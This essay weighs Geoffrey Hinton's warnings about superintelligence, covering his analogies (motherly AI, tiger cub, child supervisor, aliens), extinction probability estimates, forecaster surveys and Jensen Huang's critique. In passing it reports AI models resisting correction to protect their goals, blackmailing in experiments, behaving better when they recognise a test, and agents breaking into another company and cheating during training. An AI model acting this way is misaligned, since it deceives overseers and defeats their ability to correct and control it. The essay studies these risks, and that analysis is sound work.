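In the Queen's lecture, Hinton accepted that some superintelligent AIs would be bad and proposed that the motherly ones should police the bad ones "because we can't". That could work if the motherly AIs were stronger or more numerous than the bad ones, and noticed the trouble in time. But copies of the same model would probably share the same faults, and OpenAI's agents hardly policed one another in July 2026.

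### Would a caring AI stay caring?

The commentary *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* uses Hinton's own reasoning against him. He says an AI will work out for itself that it needs to survive. Care for people, though, would be a preference somebody trained into it. The commentary predicts that self-preservation will win when the two conflict.

Survival is only a subgoal in Hinton's argument, but this objection treats it as a rival goal. If an AI's main goal is to keep people safe, it has no reason to survive at their expense, just as a lifeguard who needs to stay afloat to save a swimmer has no reason to do so by pushing the swimmer under. The objection does work against an AI that cares only a little about people and much more about some other task. It would also work against one that had picked up a wish to survive from its training data, as some of the models in the blackmail experiments may have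 done.

It is harder to say whether an AI that can change itself would keep a mother's concern for people. According to zhangxinyue, Hinton replies that most would choose to, because they would want people to live. Stephen Omohundro had made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now.

Suppose someone offers a mother a pill that would stop her minding when her baby cries. She would sleep much better, but the chance that her baby is properly looked after would fall from 99% to 60%. She wouldn't mind that after taking the pill, but she refuses it because she has to decide beforehand, when she still minds very much.

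Hinton's best reply to his critics is that an AI could take steps to protect its care for humans if it understood its own design, whereas a mother's chemical instinct can fade whether or not she wants it to.

The same argument applies to any goal. If training produced an AI that cared about people's ratings, or cared about people in a slightly wrong way, that AI would also resist correction. Its designers would have to make it care about people in the right way before it became able to stop them from changing it.

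The argument also doesn't cover changes the AI didn't choose. A company might retrain it to be more profitable, or the AI might build a successor and fail to pass on its care. EconoTimes reports that on Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code.

### The tiger cub

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton compared AI to a very cute tiger cub kept as a pet, which can easily become dangerous when it grows up (China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025)). In the Queen's lecture he said the owner can either give the cub to a zoo or find a way to be certain it won't want to kill them later.

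The tiger cub comparison makes one very good point, which is that good behaviour by an AI that couldn't get away with anything else is weak evidence of what it would do with more power. A newborn tiger weighs about a kilogram and an adult male about 200. The cub's owner may have seen years of affectionate behaviour, but all of it comes from a time when the tiger could not have killed anyone.

A tiger grows up dangerous because it inherits a predator's body and behaviour, which its owner's affection doesn't remove. In 2003 a tiger that had worked with the magician Roy Horn for years seized him by the neck during a show in Las Vegas. An AI's disposition comes from training instead, and the people who train it can change its weights, while a tiger's owner can't alter its brain in that way. Hinton's analogy therefore gives us a reason to find out what an AI's disposition is, but it isn't evidence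 that the disposition resembles a tiger's.

Hinton partly concedes this. At Queen's he contrasted tigers with lions, which are social and might spare an owner they had bonded with. Since lions are about as strong as tigers, he must mean a difference in disposition. In Shanghai he said that the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of those for making AI smarter. If so, engineers could let an AI's strength grow, as a tiger cub's does, while shaping its disposition separately. Hinton concludes that countries could share what they learn about benevolence without revealing how to build their most capable models, and he expects them to do so because no government wants AI to take over.

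Domesticated animals are the best evidence that disposition can change without strength changing. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from a fur farm, choosing in each generation the ones that were calmest with people. *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), by his colleague Lyudmila Trut, reports that by the tenth generation 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs. By the twentieth it was 35%. The foxes still had their teeth, and they hadn't learned to be friendly, because the researchers deliberately didn't train them.

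Training a neural network is closer to breeding foxes than to raising a tiger, because it changes the network's underlying character and not just its behavior. Training is also much faster than breeding, and engineers can test thousands of copies of a network before they release one. Hinton's tiger comparison therefore seems too pessimistic.

One reason for caution is that an AI may know when it is being tested. Belyaev could pick out the tame foxes to breed from because a fox that snaps at your hand doesn't know it is taking a test. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it said the situation was a test than when it said it was real. If developers keep the models that behave well in tests, they may partly be selecting for models that can recognise tests.

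Domestication also doesn't make a powerful animal safe. People have bred cattle for about 10,000 years, and cattle still kill around 20 people a year in the United States. Cattle aren't predators, but a frightened cow or a bull defending its space is heavy enough to kill a farmer. Similarly, an AI with a mild flaw in its disposition could be dangerous if it had enough power.

### A five-year-old in charge of an adult

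Hinton has compared people to small children since at least the Ai4 conference, where he asked his audience to imagine working for a playground full of three-year-olds (Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*). He said an AI would control us as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. Field reports that in Toronto in November 2026 he said getting people to oversee a superintelligence is "like asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult", except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater.

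The comparison with a child is probably his most accurate, because we would be bad supervisors for the same reason a child is: we couldn't tell good work from bad. If an accountant shows a five-year-old two sets of books, one accurate and one falsified, they look the same to her.

Children have some ability to judge whom to trust, though. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig and colleagues (2004) had one adult name familiar objects correctly while another made mistakes such as calling a ball a shoe. When the two adults then disagreed about an object the children didn't know, four-year-olds tended to believe the one who had been right before. People can test an AI the same way, by checking it on questions they can answer before relying on it for the rest. This works well against an incompetent adviser, but a dishonest one can get round it by telling the truth on the questions people can check.

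In a study by Jaswal and colleagues (2010), an adult hid a sticker in one of two places and told a child that it was in the other. Most three-year-olds kept believing the adult trial after trial, although they found nothing each time. When the adult silently used an arrow to point to the wrong place, the children learned to distrust the arrow much sooner. The study supports Hinton's worry about persuasion, since the children kept falling for what the adult said. Adults are much better at learning from being lied to, but they might not notice a superintelligence's lies.

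Some children have been in charge of adults because they were kings. Louis XIV of France became king at four, survived a civil war during his childhood, and took over the government at 22. Edward V of England was 12 when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the crown within three months, and Edward was never seen in public again.

Louis couldn't supervise his ministers, but other adults could, and many of them had reasons to want him to stay king. Edward had allies too, but Richard had enough support to overcome them. A child's safety depends mainly on other adults, and humanity has no equivalent unless other AIs can protect us. Louis also grew up. On Tenerife, Hinton suggested that AI might understand things our brains never could, just as rats will never understand prime numbers (Magdaleno, 2026, *KI als Mutter*). If he is right, the comparison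 with a child is too hopeful, because we would never catch up as a child does.

Ajeya Cotra used a similar comparison in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), and hers is more useful because the child has to choose the adult. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help her, some only want to please her, and some have plans of their own. All three kinds will do well in the interview. This is closer to what AI companies do, because training selects a model by its answers, and all three kinds of model might give the same answers.

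### Alien beings

In 2026 Hinton began to talk about aliens more often. His talk on Tenerife that October was called *Making Alien Beings*. Stuart Russell had used the same idea in *Human Compatible*, where he imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic out-of-office reply.

The alien comparison works as an argument for preparing. If aliens were on their way, we would have good reason to prepare even without knowing that they were hostile, because they would probably arrive, would be more capable than us, and might want anything. Anyone who accepts Hinton's forecast has the same reasons to prepare for superintelligence. He told Kennedy in November that people are not putting nearly enough effort into working out how to share the planet with it.

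The comparison with aliens understates how much control people have over AI. Nobody could delay an alien fleet, but AI arrives only because companies build it, and governments could make them stop or wait. People are also still shaping AI's character, whereas aliens would arrive with theirs already formed. And engineers can study today's models, which are weaker than the ones Hinton fears but often have similar faults.

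AI models are also much less foreign than aliens would be, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In the Nobel interview Hinton said twice that more intelligent AI will be "like us". Much of the Queen's lecture is about the similarities, one of which is that people also make things up. John Dean, a White House lawyer, testified under oath about meetings with President Nixon without knowing that they had been taped. When the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the recordings, he found that Dean had been wrong about many details, although he was trying to tell the truth. Hinton thinks that chatbots produce false memories in much the same way.

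He can hold both views without contradicting himself. A chatbot may understand a sentence much as we do and know much of what we know, yet still be alien because it can run as a thousand copies that share what they learn, and can start again from a backup after somebody destroys its computer.

AI's human side isn't entirely reassuring. AI learned about kindness from human writing, but it also learned about blackmail and conquest. An alien would have to study us for years before it could persuade us as well as a chatbot can now, and we would be on our guard with it. It is much harder to stay wary of a chatbot that writes like a helpful colleague, even if we know very little about what it would do with more power.

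## How much danger can be inferred from having no precedent?

In September 2026 the BBC asked Hinton whether there was more than a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He started from the lack of precedent, saying "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us" and then "We don't know what's going to happen," according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one.

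Novelty is a good reason for uncertainty, because we have no past cases to show how often things end badly. But the 10% figure doesn't follow from novelty. To infer danger, Hinton also needs premises about what smarter machines would want and whether people could stop them. A case for precaution can start from uncertainty alone, but it also requires that the possible loss be permanent and the precautions tolerable.

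Novelty doesn't even always imply uncertainty, because a good theory can stand in for experience. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They had no precedent, but they knew enough nuclear physics to calculate that any such fire would lose energy faster than it produced it. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one kind of lithium in it would hardly react. Nobody has a theory of AI that would allow even a flawed calculation of this kind, so Hinton is right that we don't know.

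Hinton remarked in 2023 that people normally get it wrong the first time. If that were true and strong enough, he could infer danger from novelty. It is partly true. The first person to receive a human heart transplant, in 1967, lived for 18 days. But the first crewed Moon landing succeeded, and most failed first attempts harm only a few people. Hinton also has to show that a mistake with superintelligence would be impossible to undo, which again depends on whether it would seek control and whether it would succeed.

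### Which past cases count?

Forecasters often estimate the chance of a new event from a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble it. AI belongs to several reference classes, and they lead to very different estimates.

People have invented thousands of technologies, and none has ended humanity. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for turning a record like this into a probability. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, then

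chance that it happens next time = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If we count 100 past technologies as important enough to compare with AI, the chance that the next one ends humanity is 1/102, or about 1%.

We can also compare AI to a more capable rival species. Neanderthals, Denisovans and at least two small island species of human were alive when *Homo sapiens* began to spread out of Africa. All four are extinct, so the same rule gives 5/6, or 83%.

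Neither figure is strong evidence. Nobody would be here to count a technology that had killed everyone, so the first record could not have included one. In the second, researchers still disagree about how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to the other species' disappearance. Mammals are a larger set and give a different result. Only 1 or 2% of mammal species have died out since 1500, even though all of them share the planet with us. But nearly all large wild mammals now live only where people let them, so this comparison suggests that human extinction is unlikely and loss of control is very likely.

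The main problem is that we can't choose between these reference classes without first deciding whether AI will pursue goals of its own. An AI that only does what its users direct belongs with steam engines and vaccines, while one with its own goals is more like a rival species. Anyone who picks a reference class has therefore assumed an answer to whether AI will seek control, and can't use the resulting percentage as evidence for that answer.

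In his 2023 conversation with Leslie, Krakauer said the appropriate comparisons were firearms, nuclear weapons and land mines, which are all tools. He granted that autonomy would make a difference, as it would in a nuclear weapon with a mind of its own, but he thought it a very strong claim that a program that predicted the next word had any. So far, he said, such programs were about as dangerous as junk mail. That was a reasonable view in 2023, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company without instructions to do so, and the autonomy he thought was missing is now at least partly there. Those agents still weren't much like a rival species, since they were trying to pass a test.

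### Where the 10 to 20% comes from

In December 2024, Hinton told the BBC's Today programme that the chance of human extinction within three decades was 10 to 20%; he had previously said 10%, as Common Dreams notes. In July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". A month later he gave the estimate of 10% within a decade, and in November he told Kennedy only that there was "a significant chance".

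The number has barely changed, but it now describes a different risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, whereas a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, three times as much. Catastrophic harm is also a broader outcome than extinction, since it would include a disaster that killed a billion people. Either Hinton has become considerably more worried or he doesn't attach much importance to the exact question, and probably both are true.

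In a question-and-answer session in June 2024 with METR, a group that tests AI models, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. He usually gave a figure of 10 to 20% because other people thought the risk was lower, and that range seemed plausible once he took everyone's opinions into account.

That is a sensible way to make a forecast, because when well-informed people disagree, the average of their views is usually more accurate than most of the individual views. But it makes Hinton's figure weak evidence for anyone else. If he moves his estimate towards his colleagues' and they then cite it to support their own, that support comes partly from their own views. The figure also can't be the result of the argument about intelligence and control, because that argument led him to more than 50%.

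In the BBC interview he also said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). There is a good argument for this, even though he thinks nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Suppose you think there is a one in four chance that the pessimists are broadly right, and that if they are, the risk is 40%. The total risk is then 10%, even if there is no risk when they are wrong. To get the total down to 1%, you would have to be 97.5% sure that the pessimists are wrong, and it is hard to be so sure about something nobody has ever seen.

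This is the best argument from novelty to danger, but it also requires that the pessimists' view deserve a one in four chance, which novelty alone can't show. People could invent a frightening story about any new technology, and most of those stories would deserve almost no weight. Whether the pessimists' view deserves more depends on the evidence about goals and control.

### Multiplying three probabilities

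A takeover requires superintelligence to arrive, to seek control, and to succeed. The probability of all three is

P(arrives) × P(seeks control, if it arrives) × P(succeeds, if it seeks control)

The numbers that follow are only illustrations. Someone worried about AI might choose 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 for the next 30 years:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, or 16%

A sceptic might choose 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2:

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.003, or 0.3%

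The worried person's answer is 53 times the sceptic's, although neither made an outlandish estimate. They disagree by a factor of about 2.7 on arrival, 8 on seeking control and 2.5 on success, so most of the gap comes from their views on whether AI will seek control. Faster progress in AI can't settle their argument, because even if the mathematical results of 2026 persuaded the sceptic to raise the chance of arrival to 0.8, the sceptic's answer would still be only 0.8%.

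The novelty claim is a reason to be uncertain about all three numbers, but it doesn't give a value for any of them. Their product is the probability of a takeover, while Hinton's 10 to 20% usually refers to extinction. If half of all takeovers would kill everyone, the worried person's 16% chance of a takeover becomes an 8% chance of extinction.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked about the period up to 2070 and used six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

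- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and outdoes people at tasks that bring power: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build and use it: 80%.
- It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power than to build a version that does but still looks attractive to use: 40%.
- Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
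- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's potential: 95%.

The product is about 5%. By the following year Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The steps make it easy to see where two people disagree, but don't settle the disagreement. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the risk above 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%.

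Breaking a forecast into steps can also lower the final probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded that institute, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps with a 70% chance each multiply to about 12%, so an author can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. People also tend to forget how much each step, if it happens, should change their estimate of the next. For example, companies that have already released dangerous systems despite warnings probably wouldn't catch the problem later. The three-step version is less prone to this fallacy, though each of its estimates covers more assumptions.

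### What researchers and forecasters say

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 16%. Hinton's range is above the median and close to the mean.

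The answers depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked a different group about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. If both groups were reasoning consistently, this median should not have been higher than the first, because the second question covers only some of the ways the first outcome could happen. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but the exact percentages mean little.

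Trained forecasters are much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) spent months debating threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The two groups mostly failed to persuade each other.

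Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as who will win an election, and their record on AI is less impressive. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. But when the institute checked a range of such questions, it found little connection between people's accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. We would expect this from the three-step product, because someone can badly underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it will seek control.

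Both exercises took place before the results in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face, so the same people might answer differently today. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, The News International reports. He has seen far more of the evidence than most forecasters, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to choose a job like his.

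### Could 10 to 20% be too low?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone. They think training shapes an AI's goals so indirectly that it will end up with strange goals nobody asked for. The AI would then use the world's energy and materials for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect. In the three-step product, this argument puts the probability that the AI seeks control and the probability that it succeeds both close to 1.

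A lack of precedent doesn't rule out a confident prediction, because uncertainty about details doesn't always mean uncertainty about the outcome. You have no idea which lottery numbers will come up next week, and for that reason you can be almost certain your ticket will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same reasoning applies to an AI's goals. Very few of the possible goals would let people live well, so they expect a bad outcome unless engineers can specify the goals precisely. Hinton, however, says that anyone who thinks a takeover is inevitable is crazy.

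So the disagreement is over how reliably engineers can give an AI the goals they intend. Unlike a lottery draw, training isn't random, and it has produced chatbots that mostly behave as their makers intended. But OpenAI's training rewarded elaborate cheating without anyone choosing it, and all the good behaviour so far has come from models that couldn't take over. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right, but near certainty would require a much better understanding of how training shapes goals than anyone has.

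### Huang's attack

The most prominent critic of Hinton's estimate in 2026 was Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. In an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, published on 23 September, he said that the 10% figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist didn't make it scientific. He called it irresponsible, according to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*. Constantin also quotes him as saying, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

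Huang is right that the figure isn't a scientific measurement, and Hinton had said much the same on CNN a month earlier. But a few days before the interview, Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That is also a prediction, and if nobody can calculate the risk, nobody can show that it is zero. His prediction needs far more evidence than 10% does, because a probability of zero means that no evidence could ever change his mind.

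Huang's other charge, about Hinton's record, rests mainly on a prediction about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Ten years have now passed, and Hinton's advice was bad. A hospital that had followed it would now be very short of radiologists. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists' average income had risen to about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Steve Lohr reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

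Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This only partly defends his prediction. Programs now match specialists at finding some abnormalities in scans, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses. When programs made reading scans quicker, hospitals could also order more of them. Hinton predicted what would happen in hospitals from what programs could do in tests, and he left out most of the other factors involved.

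That mistake should make us more cautious about his forecasts of AI's effect on the world, including on human survival. But "all of his predictions" is plainly false. Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would learn to do complicated things when most of his colleagues disagreed, and his forecast about mathematicians in May 2026 was too cautious. He seems to be much better at judging what networks will be able to learn than how institutions will respond. We can't tell from either record whether he can judge what a superintelligence would want.

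### Would you get on the bus?

Hinton replied to Huang in the Guardian in October. He said he had made no specific prediction and was only warning that the danger was serious. According to Constantin, he argued that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

This is an argument for precaution, and it doesn't depend on the 10% being accurate. You would also stay off the bus at 5%, or if one mechanic said 1% and another said 20%. The argument works because the crash would be final and waiting for another bus is a minor inconvenience.

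Nick Bostrom disputes the second part. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, where a patient may well accept a 10% chance of dying on the operating table. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Some rough arithmetic shows what depends on the estimate. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that a superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A one-year delay then saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

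30 million / 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points

If the risk is 10%, a year of safety research would have to remove only about a 27th of it to justify the delay. If the risk is 0.3%, the delay isn't worth it even if the research removes the risk completely.

This counts only people alive now and treats every expected death as equally bad. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. Anyone who thinks losing everyone is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should also accept a much longer delay. Another reason to wait is that people can end a delay whenever they like but can't reverse extinction. But a delay helps only if researchers use the time well and other countries delay too.

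Uncertainty alone therefore can't justify every precaution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against taking any risk would forbid everything, including precautions, because they have risks too. The bus passenger needs some reason to think this bus is worse than others. For AI, the blackmail experiments and the real attacks of 2026 provide such a reason, though they don't show whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

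### Precedent and present harms

Krakauer thinks policy should start from arguments with strong precedent. He told Leslie that these are the only arguments that interest him, and that the rest is metaphysics. Algorithms already help to decide who gets a loan, whom the police stop and who gets bail, so he would ask whether better algorithms will make those decisions fairer or less fair. He also suspects that talk of extinction is an unconscious sales pitch, because people are secretly excited by the thought of robots devouring them.

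The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of AI doom both advertise the machines' power and draw attention away from badly paid data workers, automated surveillance and the theft of artists' work. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), tracing the ambition to build general AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. They also argue on engineering grounds that researchers should build systems for specific tasks, because nobody can properly test a system that has no defined purpose.

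The engineering argument is the strongest, and it supports Hinton. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry, but nobody can list everything a superintelligence might do. Gebru and Torres therefore conclude that people shouldn't try to build one, which is close to what Hinton wants. Where the ambition to build one came from matters less, because a machine could be dangerous whatever its designers believed.

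Leslie replied to Krakauer that people don't have to swap one worry for the other. Krakauer answered that there was no evidence for the larger one. That was a fair answer in 2023, but it would be hard to give now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the separate claim that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, using more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read about extinction worried more about it but no less about bias or misinformation, which had concerned them more than extinction to begin with.

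The experiments measured what people worried about, not how legislators spend their time, and a parliament that passes one AI law in a year may well have to choose which kind of harm to address. Still, some measures help with both. For example, outside testers who check whether a model can break into computers could also check whether it treats loan applicants fairly.

### What Hinton asks for

Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models. He told The Atlantic that senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe (Ma). In October 2026, he, Bengio and about 400 other scientists also asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record each containment failure (Constantin).

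These demands are justified if novelty creates uncertainty. If we don't know what a new system will do, we should find out, and testing costs little compared with training. People can agree with this without accepting Hinton's 10% estimate. Huang doesn't accept it, but he also supports outside auditors. According to Dina, he even said that if laboratories have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

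Regulation that forces companies to act on the results has a bigger downside, because rules slow down useful products as well as dangerous ones, so it needs the argument for precaution. A weak form of that argument is enough, since the break-ins of 2026 harmed real companies, and governments regulate cars and medicines for much smaller dangers than extinction. Hinton said on Today that the profit motive wouldn't be enough to make large companies develop AI safely, and that only government could force them to do more safety research. Ma reports that he says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

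Hinton's most ambitious demand, however, is a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which calls for such a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This is consistent with steering AI development rather than stopping it only if the ban covers superintelligence and leaves the rest of AI free to develop.

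Justifying a ban like that requires the full argument for precaution and part of the inference from novelty to danger. Scientists who can't agree whether the risk is 0.3% or 77% are unlikely to reach a consensus within a year. If they took ten years, by the rough arithmetic above, the delay would lose 300 million lives, and the ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 3.75 percentage points to be worth it for people alive today. At Hinton's 10%, it would have to remove more than a third of the risk, which ten years of research might do. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even removing all the risk would save fewer people alive today than the delay would lose, so the case for the ban would have to rest on future generations or on a special aversion to losing everything.
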